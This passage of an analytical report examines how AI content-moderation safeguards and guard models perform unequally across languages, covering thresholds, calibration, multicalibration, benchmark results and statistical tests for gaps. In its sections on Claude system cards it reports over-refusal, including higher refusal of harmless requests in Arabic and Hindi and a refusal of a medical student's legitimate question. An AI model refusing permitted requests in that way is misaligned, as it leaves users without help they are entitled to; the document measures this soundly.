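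A company can make burden look smaller by discouraging appeals. Suppose all 10 wrongly flagged people in B appeal and wait six days each, for a total of 60 days. The company then hides the appeal button, and only two of them find it. If the company counts only time spent waiting on appeals, the recorded burden falls to 12 days. But if the other eight posts would each have stayed of interest for 30 days, the people who wrote them lose another 240 days, and the true total more than quadruples. Burden also looks smaller when people stop posting for fear of a ban, because the formula then counts fewer harmless uses.

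The definition of social burden avoids the first of these errors because it includes the effort deserving people would need to make to get the right decision, even if they decide not to make it. A company could apply this by taking a random sample of harmless posts that it flagged in each language and following every one until it was restored or no longer mattered, including posts whose users never appealed. To avoid the second error, it could compare the burden per 1,000 harmless posts in each language and report separately how many people had stopped posting. It would still need speakers of each language to judge which flagged posts were harmless, and it may not be able to find them if it already can't find speakers to handle appeals.

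## The case for scores that mean the same in every language

Suppose a safeguard gives one message in Tamil and one in English the same 11% chance of being harmful. On the view that scores should mean the same in every language, the company should flag both messages or neither, and accept whatever recall and false-positive rates follow. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend this approach for decisions such as bail and lending. They advise decision-makers to estimate each person's risk as accurately as the data allow, then apply one threshold to everyone, chosen by weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives.

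### One threshold set by costs

Let *c*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a wrongful flag and *c*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss. Flagging does less damage on average than letting a message through once the probability of harm reaches

*t* = *c*<sub>FP</sub> / (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>).

This is the formula from the first section, with the harm of each kind of error written separately instead of as a ratio. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the company should set its threshold at 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

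Corbett-Davies and Goel's full version also includes the benefits of correct decisions. Suppose each harmless message that gets through does as much good as a wrongful flag does damage. The threshold then rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 19), or about 9.5%, because flagging a harmless message also prevents the good it would have done.

The safeguard ranks messages less well in language B than in language A, so at a single cut-off of 11%, B has lower recall (41% instead of 75%) and a slightly higher false-positive rate (1.3% instead of 1%). But the company acts at the same probability of harm in both languages, which it wouldn't do if it equalised recall, false-positive rates or precision. The table shows the probability of harm at which the company would start flagging in B, and the total damage per 100,000 messages if a wrongful flag counts as 1 and a miss as 8.3, the ratio that an 11% threshold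 implies.

| Setting in Language B | Probability of harm at the threshold | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Same calibrated cut-off as A | 11% | 6,200 |
| Same false-positive rate as A | 13% | 6,200 |
| Same precision as A | 25% | 6,700 |
| Same recall as A | 2% | 11,200 |

To equalise recall, the company would have to remove messages in B that are 98% likely to be harmless while leaving up messages in A that are five times as likely to be harmful. Equalising the false-positive rate would barely change the damage, so a supporter of one standard has little reason to oppose it in this example.

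Corbett-Davies and Goel use data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and suppose that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalising false-positive rates between black and white defendants would require a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other, so judges would release some people while detaining others who were less dangerous. The group with the 31% threshold would also suffer more crime, since victims of violence usually know their attacker. A lenient safety threshold for one language could likewise expose its speakers to more abuse from within their own community.

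Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that error rates are a poor guide to how a system treats people, because they average over cases far from the threshold. Suppose speakers of B began posting twice as many harmless messages, and the extra ones were all birthday greetings that scored close to zero. The false-positive rate in B would halve, to about 0.6%, although the safeguard treated every other message as before. Less accurate predictions can also lower the rate. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk estimates for black defendants less accurate, the two groups' false-positive rates became equal only once the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

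### When confidence doesn't fall with accuracy

A single threshold applies the same standard in every language only if scores match the actual chance of harm in each one. If a score of 0.11 means an 11% chance of harm in English but 5% in Tamil, the company is unknowingly applying two standards. Long considers calibration necessary for a fair procedure because acting on miscalibrated scores amounts to using the wrong thresholds.

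*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* tested how well thresholds carry over between languages. It covered 25 decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer to a fixed question, such as whether a request is harmful. The researchers gave the models the same items in English and 13 other languages, so differences in difficulty between test sets couldn't explain the results. The tasks ranged from general knowledge to content safety. Every model was less accurate in each of the 13 other languages than in English, but confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy on average.

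For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of accepted answers in English were correct. With the same threshold in Tamil, only 90% were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled, even though fewer answers cleared the threshold in Tamil (80%) than in English (85%).

These thresholds apply to the model's confidence in whichever answer it picks, while a safeguard's threshold applies to the probability of harm, but overconfidence distorts both. If a safeguard is overconfident in Tamil, more than 5% of the messages it scores at 0.95 are harmless, and more than 5% of those it scores at 0.05 are harmful. Overconfidence was worse than average in the safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points outside English and confidence by only 1.3. In Swahili safety tasks, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points.

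A company can correct a threshold for a language by using labelled items in that language. The next table shows the percentage of accepted answers that were correct at the English threshold and at thresholds fitted on 50, 200 or 500 labelled items. The last column shows how many answers the models could still give when the threshold was set for 95% accuracy in that language. In English, they could give about 85% of answers with the same target.

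| Language | English threshold | 50 items | 200 items | 500 items | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 90.0 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 60.0% |
| Swahili | 90.6 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 61.5% |
| Hindi | 91.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 70.8% |
| German | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 79.9% |
| Average of 13 languages | 92.6 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 73.4% |

Two hundred items bring accuracy close to the target in every language, but the models can then decide only 60% of cases in Tamil. Confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, where the AUC is 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the same items in English. The company has to send the other 40% of cases to a person or a better model, or tolerate more errors.

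### Why machine-translated tests look too easy

Companies often test smaller languages on items translated from English, and the choice of translator affects the result. In the same study, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items translated or written by people, but by only 0.6 on items translated by a language model. That comparison mixes different tasks and languages, so the researchers also ran a controlled one. They gave the models a human translation and a language model's translation of the same items, which came from a reading test and a test of logical inference.

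The models did better on the language model's translations than on the human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On the Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation and 6.2 points below with the language model's. Overconfidence on that test also fell, from 3.9 points to 0.6. This is probably because a language model's translation stays close to the English original, which makes it easier for other models to process than ordinary Tamil.

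The comparison covers two tests and one translator, so the size of the effect may vary. But it suggests that a company that set its Tamil threshold using machine-translated text would accept too many wrong answers on text from real users. Text that people wrote in their own language may be harder still. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* measured how often requests cleared a confidence threshold of 0.9 in English and in another language, counting only requests that three commercial services classified correctly in both. The English version cleared it 9 to 12 percentage points more often when the requests had been translated from English into 50 languages. The gap was 25 to 33 points when native speakers had written the requests in 16 African languages and the English version was the translation. The second group contains more low-resource languages, which probably explains part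 of the difference.

### How to recalibrate scores

Temperature scaling is one of the simplest ways to correct overconfident scores. It converts a score *p* into log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], divides them by a number *T*, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.2. With *T* = 2, the log-odds become 1.1, or odds of 3 to 1, and the score becomes 0.75. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. The company picks the temperature that best fits the scores to a set of labelled messages, and it can pick a different one for each language.

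Fitting a temperature on 500 labelled items per language reduced the decision models' average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. To compute this error, researchers sort answers into bands of confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps. With 50 items per language, the error didn't improve. A temperature fitted on English overcorrected, turning 2.7 points of overconfidence into 2.1 points of underconfidence. For two models built on Qwen3.5, even 500 items in the right language raised the error from 4.8% to 8.9%, so a company should check the corrected scores on fresh data before using them.

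A single temperature can't fix every fault, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and can't move a score from below 0.5 to above it. In the first section's example, every score in the second language was half as high as it should have been, so 80% of messages scored 0.4 were harmful. To fix this, the company could sort labelled messages in that language into score bands and replace each score with the share of messages in its band that are harmful. Messages scored 0.4 would then get 0.8. This takes more labels than fitting a temperature, because each band needs enough of them.

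Recalibrating by language can still leave errors within a language. Suppose Arabic messages scored 0.6 are harmful 60% of the time, but half of them are threats, of which 90% are harmful, and half are messages of mourning, of which 30% are. The score is calibrated for Arabic but badly wrong for mourners. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to deal with this. It requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once, such as Arabic messages, messages about death, and Arabic messages about death. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

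1. The company chooses the groups and the largest error it will tolerate, such as 0.05.
2. It searches for a group and a score band where the average score differs from the share of harmful messages by more than that.
3. It shifts the scores of those messages by the difference. The messages of mourning go from 0.6 to 0.3.
4. It searches again using the new scores, because a correction for one group can upset another, and stops when it finds no more errors above the limit.

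The process must end, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that it barely reduces accuracy. But the groups must be large enough to measure, and the company must be able to recognise them from its data.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues report in *MCGrad* (2025) that Meta uses a version of this method in hundreds of models. They think earlier versions were rarely used partly because engineers had to list every group in advance. With MCGrad, engineers only name the relevant features, such as a user's country, and an algorithm based on decision trees finds the combinations for which scores are too high or too low. It stops as soon as another round of corrections doesn't improve the scores on data it wasn't trained on.

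In live tests, MCGrad beat Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts all scores with a single formula, on 24 of 27 models. It also improved how well those 24 models ranked cases. Temperature scaling within a language can't do this because it keeps messages in the same order, whereas lowering the scores of mourners but not of people making threats changes the order. But these results are for whole models, and a model can improve overall while a small language gains nothing.

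### A score of 0.9 when harm is rare

Guard models are often released with results on public test sets. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 such sets and found that they tended to be overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' prompts, but its error ranged from 4% to 34% depending on the set. Later models have had the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was one of the strongest classifiers it tested, but that its confidence was much less reliable than its classification results would suggest.

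Even perfect calibration on a test set would not carry over to live traffic, because test sets contain far more harm. Suppose half of the messages in a test set are harmful, and a score of 0.9 is calibrated there. Before seeing the text, the odds of harm are 1 to 1. After seeing it they are 9 to 1, so the text has multiplied the odds by nine. If only 1% of live messages are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same text raises them to 9 to 99. That is a probability of about 8%. The general correction is

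live odds = test-set odds × (odds of harm in live traffic ÷ odds of harm in the test set).

The correction differs by country. At the hate rates in the *HateDay* sample, a score of 0.9 on the balanced test-set scale would mean a 13% chance of hate in India (base rate 1.7%) and a 1.8% chance in Kenya (base rate 0.2%). A company that wanted to act on posts with at least an 11% chance of hate in both countries would need a threshold of 0.88 on that scale in India and 0.98 in Kenya.

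The formula assumes that harmful and harmless messages in live traffic resemble those in the test set, but often they don't. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026), a classifier of African tweets was meant to keep the correct label among its candidates 90% of the time. After calibration on one official part of a benchmark, it did so only 80% of the time for Moroccan Arabic on another part. Live traffic is likely to differ from a test set more than those two parts differ from each other.

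A company therefore needs labels from its own traffic. A random sample would contain few harmful messages, so the company would learn more about its threshold by labelling 200 messages that score close to it. If 22 were harmful, the estimated probability of harm near the threshold would be 11%, give or take about 4 points.

### Judging a message by what other people write

When a company corrects for base rates, the same evidence can count for more in one place than in another. If a tweet from India and a tweet from Kenya both score 0.9 on the balanced test set, a company using an 11% threshold after the correction would remove the Indian one and leave the Kenyan one up. An Indian user could complain that they lost a harmless tweet because of what other Indians write. Supporters of equal false-positive rates made the same complaint about Meta's filter for the Palestinian territories.

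Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the use of group membership when it makes predictions more accurate. In Broward County, women whom the COMPAS tool scored at seven out of ten reoffended about as often as men scored at five, so judges who ignored sex would treat women too harshly. Ignoring country would treat Kenyans too harshly in the same way. If the company removed every tweet with a test-set score of 0.9, about 98% of those removed in Kenya would be harmless.

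This reply is persuasive if the alternative is a worse estimate for everyone, but a company can also rely less on country or language. An account's history, the conversation around a tweet and the relationship between sender and recipient can all distinguish an abusive user from an innocent one. Using this information more makes an innocent person's score depend less on their compatriots.

### Calibrated scores can be useless

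Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could use calibrated scores to deny loans to nearly all black applicants. If black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the bank can score people by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. Creditworthy applicants in poor neighbourhoods then get bad scores, even though the scores are accurate on average for each neighbourhood.

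A safeguard could neglect a language in the same way. If 1% of Amharic messages are harmful and the safeguard gives every message a score of 0.01, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but no message reaches a threshold of 0.11, so targets of abuse get no protection.

Real systems can have a milder form of this fault. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had nearly the same calibration error in all 51 languages, but 59% of English requests cleared the 0.9 threshold, compared with 27% in Javanese. An audit that checked only calibration error would have missed this difference. In one example, a user asked Siri for the time. The model recognised the request correctly in all three languages shown, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

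The standard reply is that calibration alone is not enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel ask for the most accurate estimates that the available information allows, and Long says that a procedure can be unfair if it is unjustifiably inaccurate. The Amharic safeguard fails that test because it ignores much of the information in a message's words. Multicalibration would detect some of this failure, since threats in Amharic form a separate group and far more than 1% of them are harmful.

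This reply makes fairness depend on how much effort a company should put into each language, and no threshold can settle that. The question is more pressing in moderation than in lending or bail. Nobody can know today whether a borrower will repay next year, so two borrowers with the same estimated risk may be alike as far as anyone can tell. But a message's meaning is usually clear to someone who speaks the language. When a safeguard gives a harmless message in Language B an 11% chance of being harmful, much of the uncertainty may come from how poorly the safeguard handles B. The message's author could reasonably object that the company is treating a weakness in its safeguard as a fact about the message.

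### Unequal costs and mistaken labels

The harm done by errors may differ by language. If a miss is normally 19 times as bad as a wrongful flag, but 38 times as bad where posts are setting off violence, the same formula gives a threshold of 1/39, or 2.6%, instead of 5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for such differences. They say a policymaker might, for example, set a higher threshold for detaining single parents because detaining them does more harm. On this view, the company should use the same method to set thresholds in every language, but the thresholds themselves can vary.

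A company can justify almost any threshold if it decides afterward how much harm each kind of error does. Publishing these estimates in advance, with reasons for any difference between languages, would make this harder. The harm also depends on who suffers it. When both kinds of error affect the same community, the threshold that does the least total harm is also the best one for that community, provided its members agree on how harmful each error is. But if abuse in one language targets speakers of another, the threshold that does the least total harm can still be bad for the targets.

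Mistaken labels are harder to deal with, because calibration compares scores with the labels, not the truth. Suppose 100 Arabic posts score 0.8 and annotators, mistaking expressions of mourning for praise of terrorists, label 80 of them harmful. The score counts as calibrated, but if careful Arabic speakers would have labelled only 40 harmful, it should have been 0.4. Corbett-Davies and Goel call such bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address it. A company can limit the problem by having people who know the language and its politics relabel a sample. But unlike a bank, which can check who repaid a loan, it has no independent record to check the new labels against.

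### Is calibration required for fairness?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is unfair in itself for the same score to mean different things for different groups. Hellman's view that accuracy concerns belief more than treatment suggests it need not be. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on the case. They start from a philosophical definition of discrimination, which involves treating members of a socially salient group worse than others, and ask whether miscalibrated scores do that.

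Loi and Heitz give two examples in which the same score means different things for two groups. In the first, people receive scores from a recommendation system, and members of one group can expect worse results, so the provider of the scores discriminates against them. In the second, a decision-maker uses the scores, but the error rates are equal and neither group ends up worse off. Loi and Heitz conclude that only the first case is unfair.

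Long's claim that calibration is necessary seems to conflict with this, but the practical difference may be small for a company that sets its own thresholds. If every score in one language is half as high as it should be, a company that knows this can halve its threshold for that language and flag the same messages as it would with corrected scores. The uncorrected scores harm nobody in that case, but they do harm if the company sells them to an app owner who uses one threshold for every language, because the owner will then miss more abuse in the language with low scores.

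## Whether moving thresholds can close the gap between languages

Moving a threshold can correct for shifted scores but not for poor ranking, so what each fairness criterion implies depends on which of these faults a safeguard has.

| What the company wants to equalise | If the scores are only shifted | If the safeguard ranks messages less well |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A new threshold equalises recall, and the false-positive rate then matches too | Matching recall causes many more wrongful flags |
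| False-positive rate | A new threshold equalises it, and recall then matches too | Matching it leaves more harm uncaught |
| User burden | A new threshold equalises how often wrongful flags happen, so only the cost of each can differ | The company has to make each flag less costly to users or leave more harm uncaught |
| The meaning of a score | Recalibration corrects the scores, and one threshold works everywhere | Recalibrated scores mean the same thing, but if the ranking is close to chance, no message may reach the threshold |

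If most gaps between languages came from shifted scores, people with different views of fairness could often agree on the same thresholds, at least where base rates are similar. When the gaps come from poor ranking, they have to choose between fairness criteria.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems separate implicit hate from harmless look-alikes. Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The look-alikes include posts that quote hate to condemn it, sentences that negate a hateful claim, and swearing for emphasis. The sentences come from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, public test suites that native speakers wrote or checked. Each language has about 140 examples of implicit hate and roughly 900 look-alikes, but in most languages the researchers tested the guard models on only about 420 of the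 look-alikes.

The study's main measure was AUC, which doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. For comparison, the study used the native speakers who had labelled the same sentences when the suites were created. It scored each annotator by averaging the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences they labelled correctly, which equals AUC for yes-or-no answers.

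The five systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, a small and a large version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. Of the 55 system-language combinations, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators called 55% of the look-alikes hateful, so the standard was low.

### A gap that comes from calibration

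At its default threshold of 0.5, the toxicity classifier missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. Its scores run much higher in Portuguese, where a typical harmless text that resembles hate scored 0.83, compared with 0.03 in French. Across the eleven languages, the classifier tended to miss less hate where it flagged more of these harmless texts (a correlation of −0.73). Scores shifted up or down by language would produce this pattern, and Sabadin and colleagues conclude that calibration determines which kind of error the classifier makes in each language.

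Setting a separate threshold for each language could therefore remove much of the gap, but it wouldn't make the classifier useful. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, and lowest in English. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the example of Languages A and B, catching 75% of implicit hate in French would mean flagging about 72% of the look-alikes. A company could report that it had closed the gap in recall even though the classifier worked badly in both languages.

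The keyword list has no threshold, but changing its length has a similar effect. The list flagged 53% of look-alikes in English and 4% in Arabic, where it missed all the implicit hate. When the researchers added common words back to the English list, misses fell from 61% to 46%, but the share of look-alikes flagged rose to 70%.

### Guard models in Arabic and romanised Hindi

The two larger guard models did much better in nine of the languages, with an average AUC of 0.81. In Arabic and romanised Hindi they were close to chance.

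| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: look-alikes flagged | Large Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Large Qwen3Guard: AUC | PolyGuard: look-alikes flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 0.77 | 64% | 3% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
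| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Moving thresholds can't close a gap like this. Under the bell-curve assumption, a guard model with an AUC of 0.81 has to flag about 29% of look-alikes to catch 75% of implicit hate. To catch the same share, a model with an AUC of 0.59 has to flag about 64% of look-alikes, and one with an AUC of 0.54 has to flag about 70%.

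In romanised Hindi, the large Qwen3Guard did barely better than random flagging. It flagged 20% of look-alikes and missed 77% of the hate, while a system that flagged a random 20% of messages would miss 80%. An auditor who checked only false positives would think romanised Hindi got the best treatment, because all three guard models flagged fewer look-alikes there than in any other language. Native speakers could read the messages well enough to reach 0.92, and even the toxicity classifier, with an AUC of 0.64, ranked them better than the guard models did.

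In Arabic, by contrast, PolyGuard flagged a larger share of look-alikes than in any other language, and its miss rate was almost three times as high as in any other language except romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues describe this as both failures occurring in one language. The evidence is stronger for the misses. PolyGuard flagged between 57% and 69% of look-alikes in every language, and by their own test, chance alone would produce a spread that wide about half the time.

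The test sentences were generated from templates, and the look-alikes are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful flags. The suites also contain different sentences in each language, and some may be harder than others. The researchers used the guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. This probably doesn't explain the results in Arabic and romanised Hindi, because the same models handled the same kinds of sentence fairly well in nine other languages. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the study may understate the gaps for speakers of smaller languages.

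The authors also have a commercial interest, because the paper argues for their company's approach, which is to detect harm from what a message does instead of the words it uses. They published their code and every system's outputs so that others can check the results.

### Other guard-model benchmarks

A language's two error rates can sometimes show that moving its threshold won't be enough to close the gap with English. Raising a threshold reduces wrongful flags but can't reduce misses, and lowering it does the opposite. If a language has more of both errors than English on the same test, no single threshold can bring both down to the English level.

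For example, the table gives the results that the developers reported in *HaloGuard 1.0* for the small and large versions of their guard model.

| Language group | Small: harmless requests flagged | Small: harmful requests missed | Large: harmless requests flagged | Large: harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
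| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The report's averages are consistent with a test of 17 languages in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If that is right, we can't assume the Hindi result holds for Tamil or Bengali. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising the small model's Hindi threshold until the model flagged only 22% of harmless requests would cut its recall from 94% to about 63%.

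HaloGuard's developers also compare these false-positive rates with 4.3%, the small model's rate on a separate set of English benchmarks, which makes every group look badly over-flagged. On the test that produced these rates, the small model's English rate was 22.1%, so it treated harmless requests in Arabic about as well as those in English.

Harmful examples made up 29% of the Indic training data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25% to 28% of the data for the other non-English groups, which did far better. These figures, which come from the developers, contradict their claim that Hindi and Thai do worse partly because their language groups had the smallest share of harmful examples in training. A company that acted on that claim might collect the wrong data.

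*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) contains test requests written directly in each language and based on AI laws and official guidance from 13 jurisdictions. Some of the harmful requests resemble professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The large Qwen3Guard model caught 4% of these and flagged almost none of the harmless requests. Its threshold may have been far too high, or it may have been unable to recognise the harm, especially since many requests broke local rules it hadn't been trained on. An AUC would help distinguish these explanations, but *BabelSafe* reports only recall and false-positive rates, pooled across all languages.

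The only results by language are F1 scores for the team's own guard model. F1 combines recall and precision, and on the disguised requests it ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across the languages. Languages with similar F1 scores can still have very different error rates. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a recall of 97% with a false-positive rate of 19% gives an F1 of 0.90, and so does a recall of 83% with a false-positive rate of 1%. The team also used five AI models to label the requests and dropped any on which fewer than four agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

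### Refusals in Claude models

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives results by language for five models. The tests cover the same seven languages as Anthropic's test of Fable 5, and the table shows three of them.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests: English | Arabic | Hindi | Refusals of harmless requests: English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
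| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.42% | 1.87% | 2.13% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.35% | 1.23% | 1.65% | 0.06% | 0.40% | 0.24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.20% | 1.31% | 1.47% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.90% | 0.13% | 0.23% | 0.35% | 1.08% | 1.03% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 0.45% | 0.94% |

The last three models refused more harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi than in English but also gave fewer unsafe answers. A more cautious threshold would produce this pattern, so these models may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in all three languages. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse in Arabic and Hindi on both measures, which a different threshold alone can't explain, although the card gives no margins of error by language.

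All these differences are small in percentage points, and Anthropic describes the variation in Sonnet 4.6's refusals as minor. The differences look larger as ratios. For example, Opus 4.5 was about seven times as likely to refuse a harmless request in Hindi as in English. Whether that matters depends on how often people ask about sensitive subjects and how much a refusal harms them.

A chatbot has no refusal threshold, but a company can change how often the chatbot refuses through a system prompt, instructions that the company's app adds to every conversation. In Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, unsafe answers fell from 3.4% to 0.8% with the app's system prompt, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.6% to 1.5%. Lowering a threshold has a similar effect. A company could in principle write different instructions for languages in which its model is too cautious. But the system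 cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 pool results from the seven languages, so they don't show whether a system prompt has the same effect in each.

### Why easy tests hide gaps

A gap between languages can look small because the test is saturated, meaning it is so easy that nearly every model gets nearly everything right. Anthropic tried to address this in early 2026 with harder tests, in which harmless questions come with long justifications or academic framing. In one example from the Opus 4.6 system card, a medical student explains a hospital assignment at length and then asks about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused, partly because the detailed background seemed designed to make the request look legitimate.

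Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.08% of harmless requests on the standard test but 8.5% on the harder one. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so the model's refusal rate on it in Hindi could be similar or much higher.

A saturated test can hide a large difference in caution between languages. Suppose a model's caution follows a bell curve in each language and is half a standard deviation higher in Hindi than in English. If the model refuses 0.04% of easy harmless requests in English, it refuses about 0.2% in Hindi, a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points that most readers wouldn't notice. If it refuses 8.5% of hard harmless requests in English, it refuses about 19% in Hindi, a gap of almost 11 points, even though the difference in caution is the same.

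Harder tests can become saturated too, as when Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the harder harmless requests. The choice of languages also makes gaps look smaller, because all seven have many speakers and plenty of text online. Machine translation can also hide gaps, since translated items tend to be easier for models than text written by native speakers.

### How to tell a real gap from chance

Small tests have the opposite problem and can make languages look unequal when they aren't. In the example from the section on equal recall, ten languages each have 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%. On average, the lowest measured error rate will be about 5% and the highest about 15%. The gap expected by chance is 9.2 points, and it rises to 11.1 points with 20 languages. With ten languages and 400 cases in each, it is still 4.6 points.

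Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test to check whether a gap is wider than chance would produce:

1. The auditor records whether the safeguard was right or wrong on each case and pools the results from all languages.
2. The auditor shuffles the results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each the same. Any difference between languages is now due to luck.
3. The auditor measures the gap between the best and worst languages, then repeats the shuffle thousands of times.
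4. If very few shuffles produce a gap as wide as the real one, the languages probably do differ.

A safeguard that misjudges one sentence will often misjudge others from the same template, which differ only in the group they name, so the researchers shuffled whole templates rather than individual sentences. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if the sentences were independent.

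For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap between languages in missed hate was 69 points, while chance alone would produce about 24. The gap in harmless look-alikes flagged was 11 points, about what chance would produce. There is therefore strong evidence that this model misses hate more often in some languages than in others, but little evidence that its rate of wrongful flags differs between them.

A common alternative, the bootstrap, resamples the cases within each language to estimate the gap's margin of error. It works badly here because the gap between the best and worst languages can't be negative. In the researchers' simulations, its 95% intervals never included the true gap when that gap was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

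Detecting a 10-point shortfall takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point one takes about 800 (see the section on equal recall). These sample sizes apply separately to each error and each type of harm, so a company checking both errors for five types of harm in ten languages would need about 20,000 cases to find 10-point shortfalls and 80,000 to find 5-point ones.

### What would settle the question for one safeguard

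A company can test whether its safeguard has shifted scores or poor ranking in a language such as Tamil. The company needs messages that native speakers wrote and labelled in Tamil and English, including harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. It uses half of the Tamil messages to find the threshold that gives Tamil the same false-positive rate as English, then measures recall on the other half at that threshold.

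If recall in Tamil now matches recall in English, the Tamil scores were shifted and the new threshold fixes the gap. If recall in Tamil is still clearly lower, the safeguard ranks Tamil messages less accurately than English ones, at least at the false-positive rate the company uses. Both faults can occur together, and then the new threshold closes part of the gap and the rest is due to ranking.

With 200 harmful messages in each language and a recall of about 75%, the margin of error on the difference in recall is between 8 and 9 points. Narrowing it to 4 points takes about 900 harmful messages in each language. A small test that finds no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the ranking is equally good in both languages.

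The company should also ask native speakers who didn't set the labels to judge the same messages. If they do worse in Tamil too, the Tamil messages may be harder or more contested, as in French. In Sabadin's results, the large Qwen3Guard fell 15 points short of native speakers in English, 27 in Arabic and 38 in romanised Hindi. Harder sentences may explain part of its low AUC in Arabic, but probably not most of it.

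### Levelling down and priority for the worst served

If the ranking is worse in some languages than in English, the company can't give every language the service that English gets, at least until it improves the safeguard. It could still equalize the large Qwen3Guard's miss rates by letting it miss 63% of implicit hate in English as well as in Arabic. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to this kind of levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

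A possible defense of it is that English-speaking users would complain, which would give the company a reason to fix Arabic. But the company could drop the rule instead, and in the meantime people targeted in English would be harmed.

A more attractive principle is priority for the worst served, which holds that improving someone's protection matters more the worse that protection is now. This gives no reason to make protection in English worse, but it can favor a project that prevents less harm in total. Suppose English and Arabic have the same number of hateful posts, and a team can catch either 40 more of every 1,000 in English or 30 more of every 1,000 in Arabic. A company that counted only the posts caught would choose English, while one that gave priority to the worst served might choose Arabic. The principle doesn't specify how much extra weight Arabic should get.

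Across nine languages, average AUC rose from 0.65 in the small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 in the large one. In English, misses fell from 15% to 9%, and the share of look-alikes flagged fell from 41% to 26%. In Arabic, the share of look-alikes flagged also fell, from 43% to 29%, but misses rose from 50% to 63%. A company that upgraded would improve its average results but protect people targeted in Arabic less than before.

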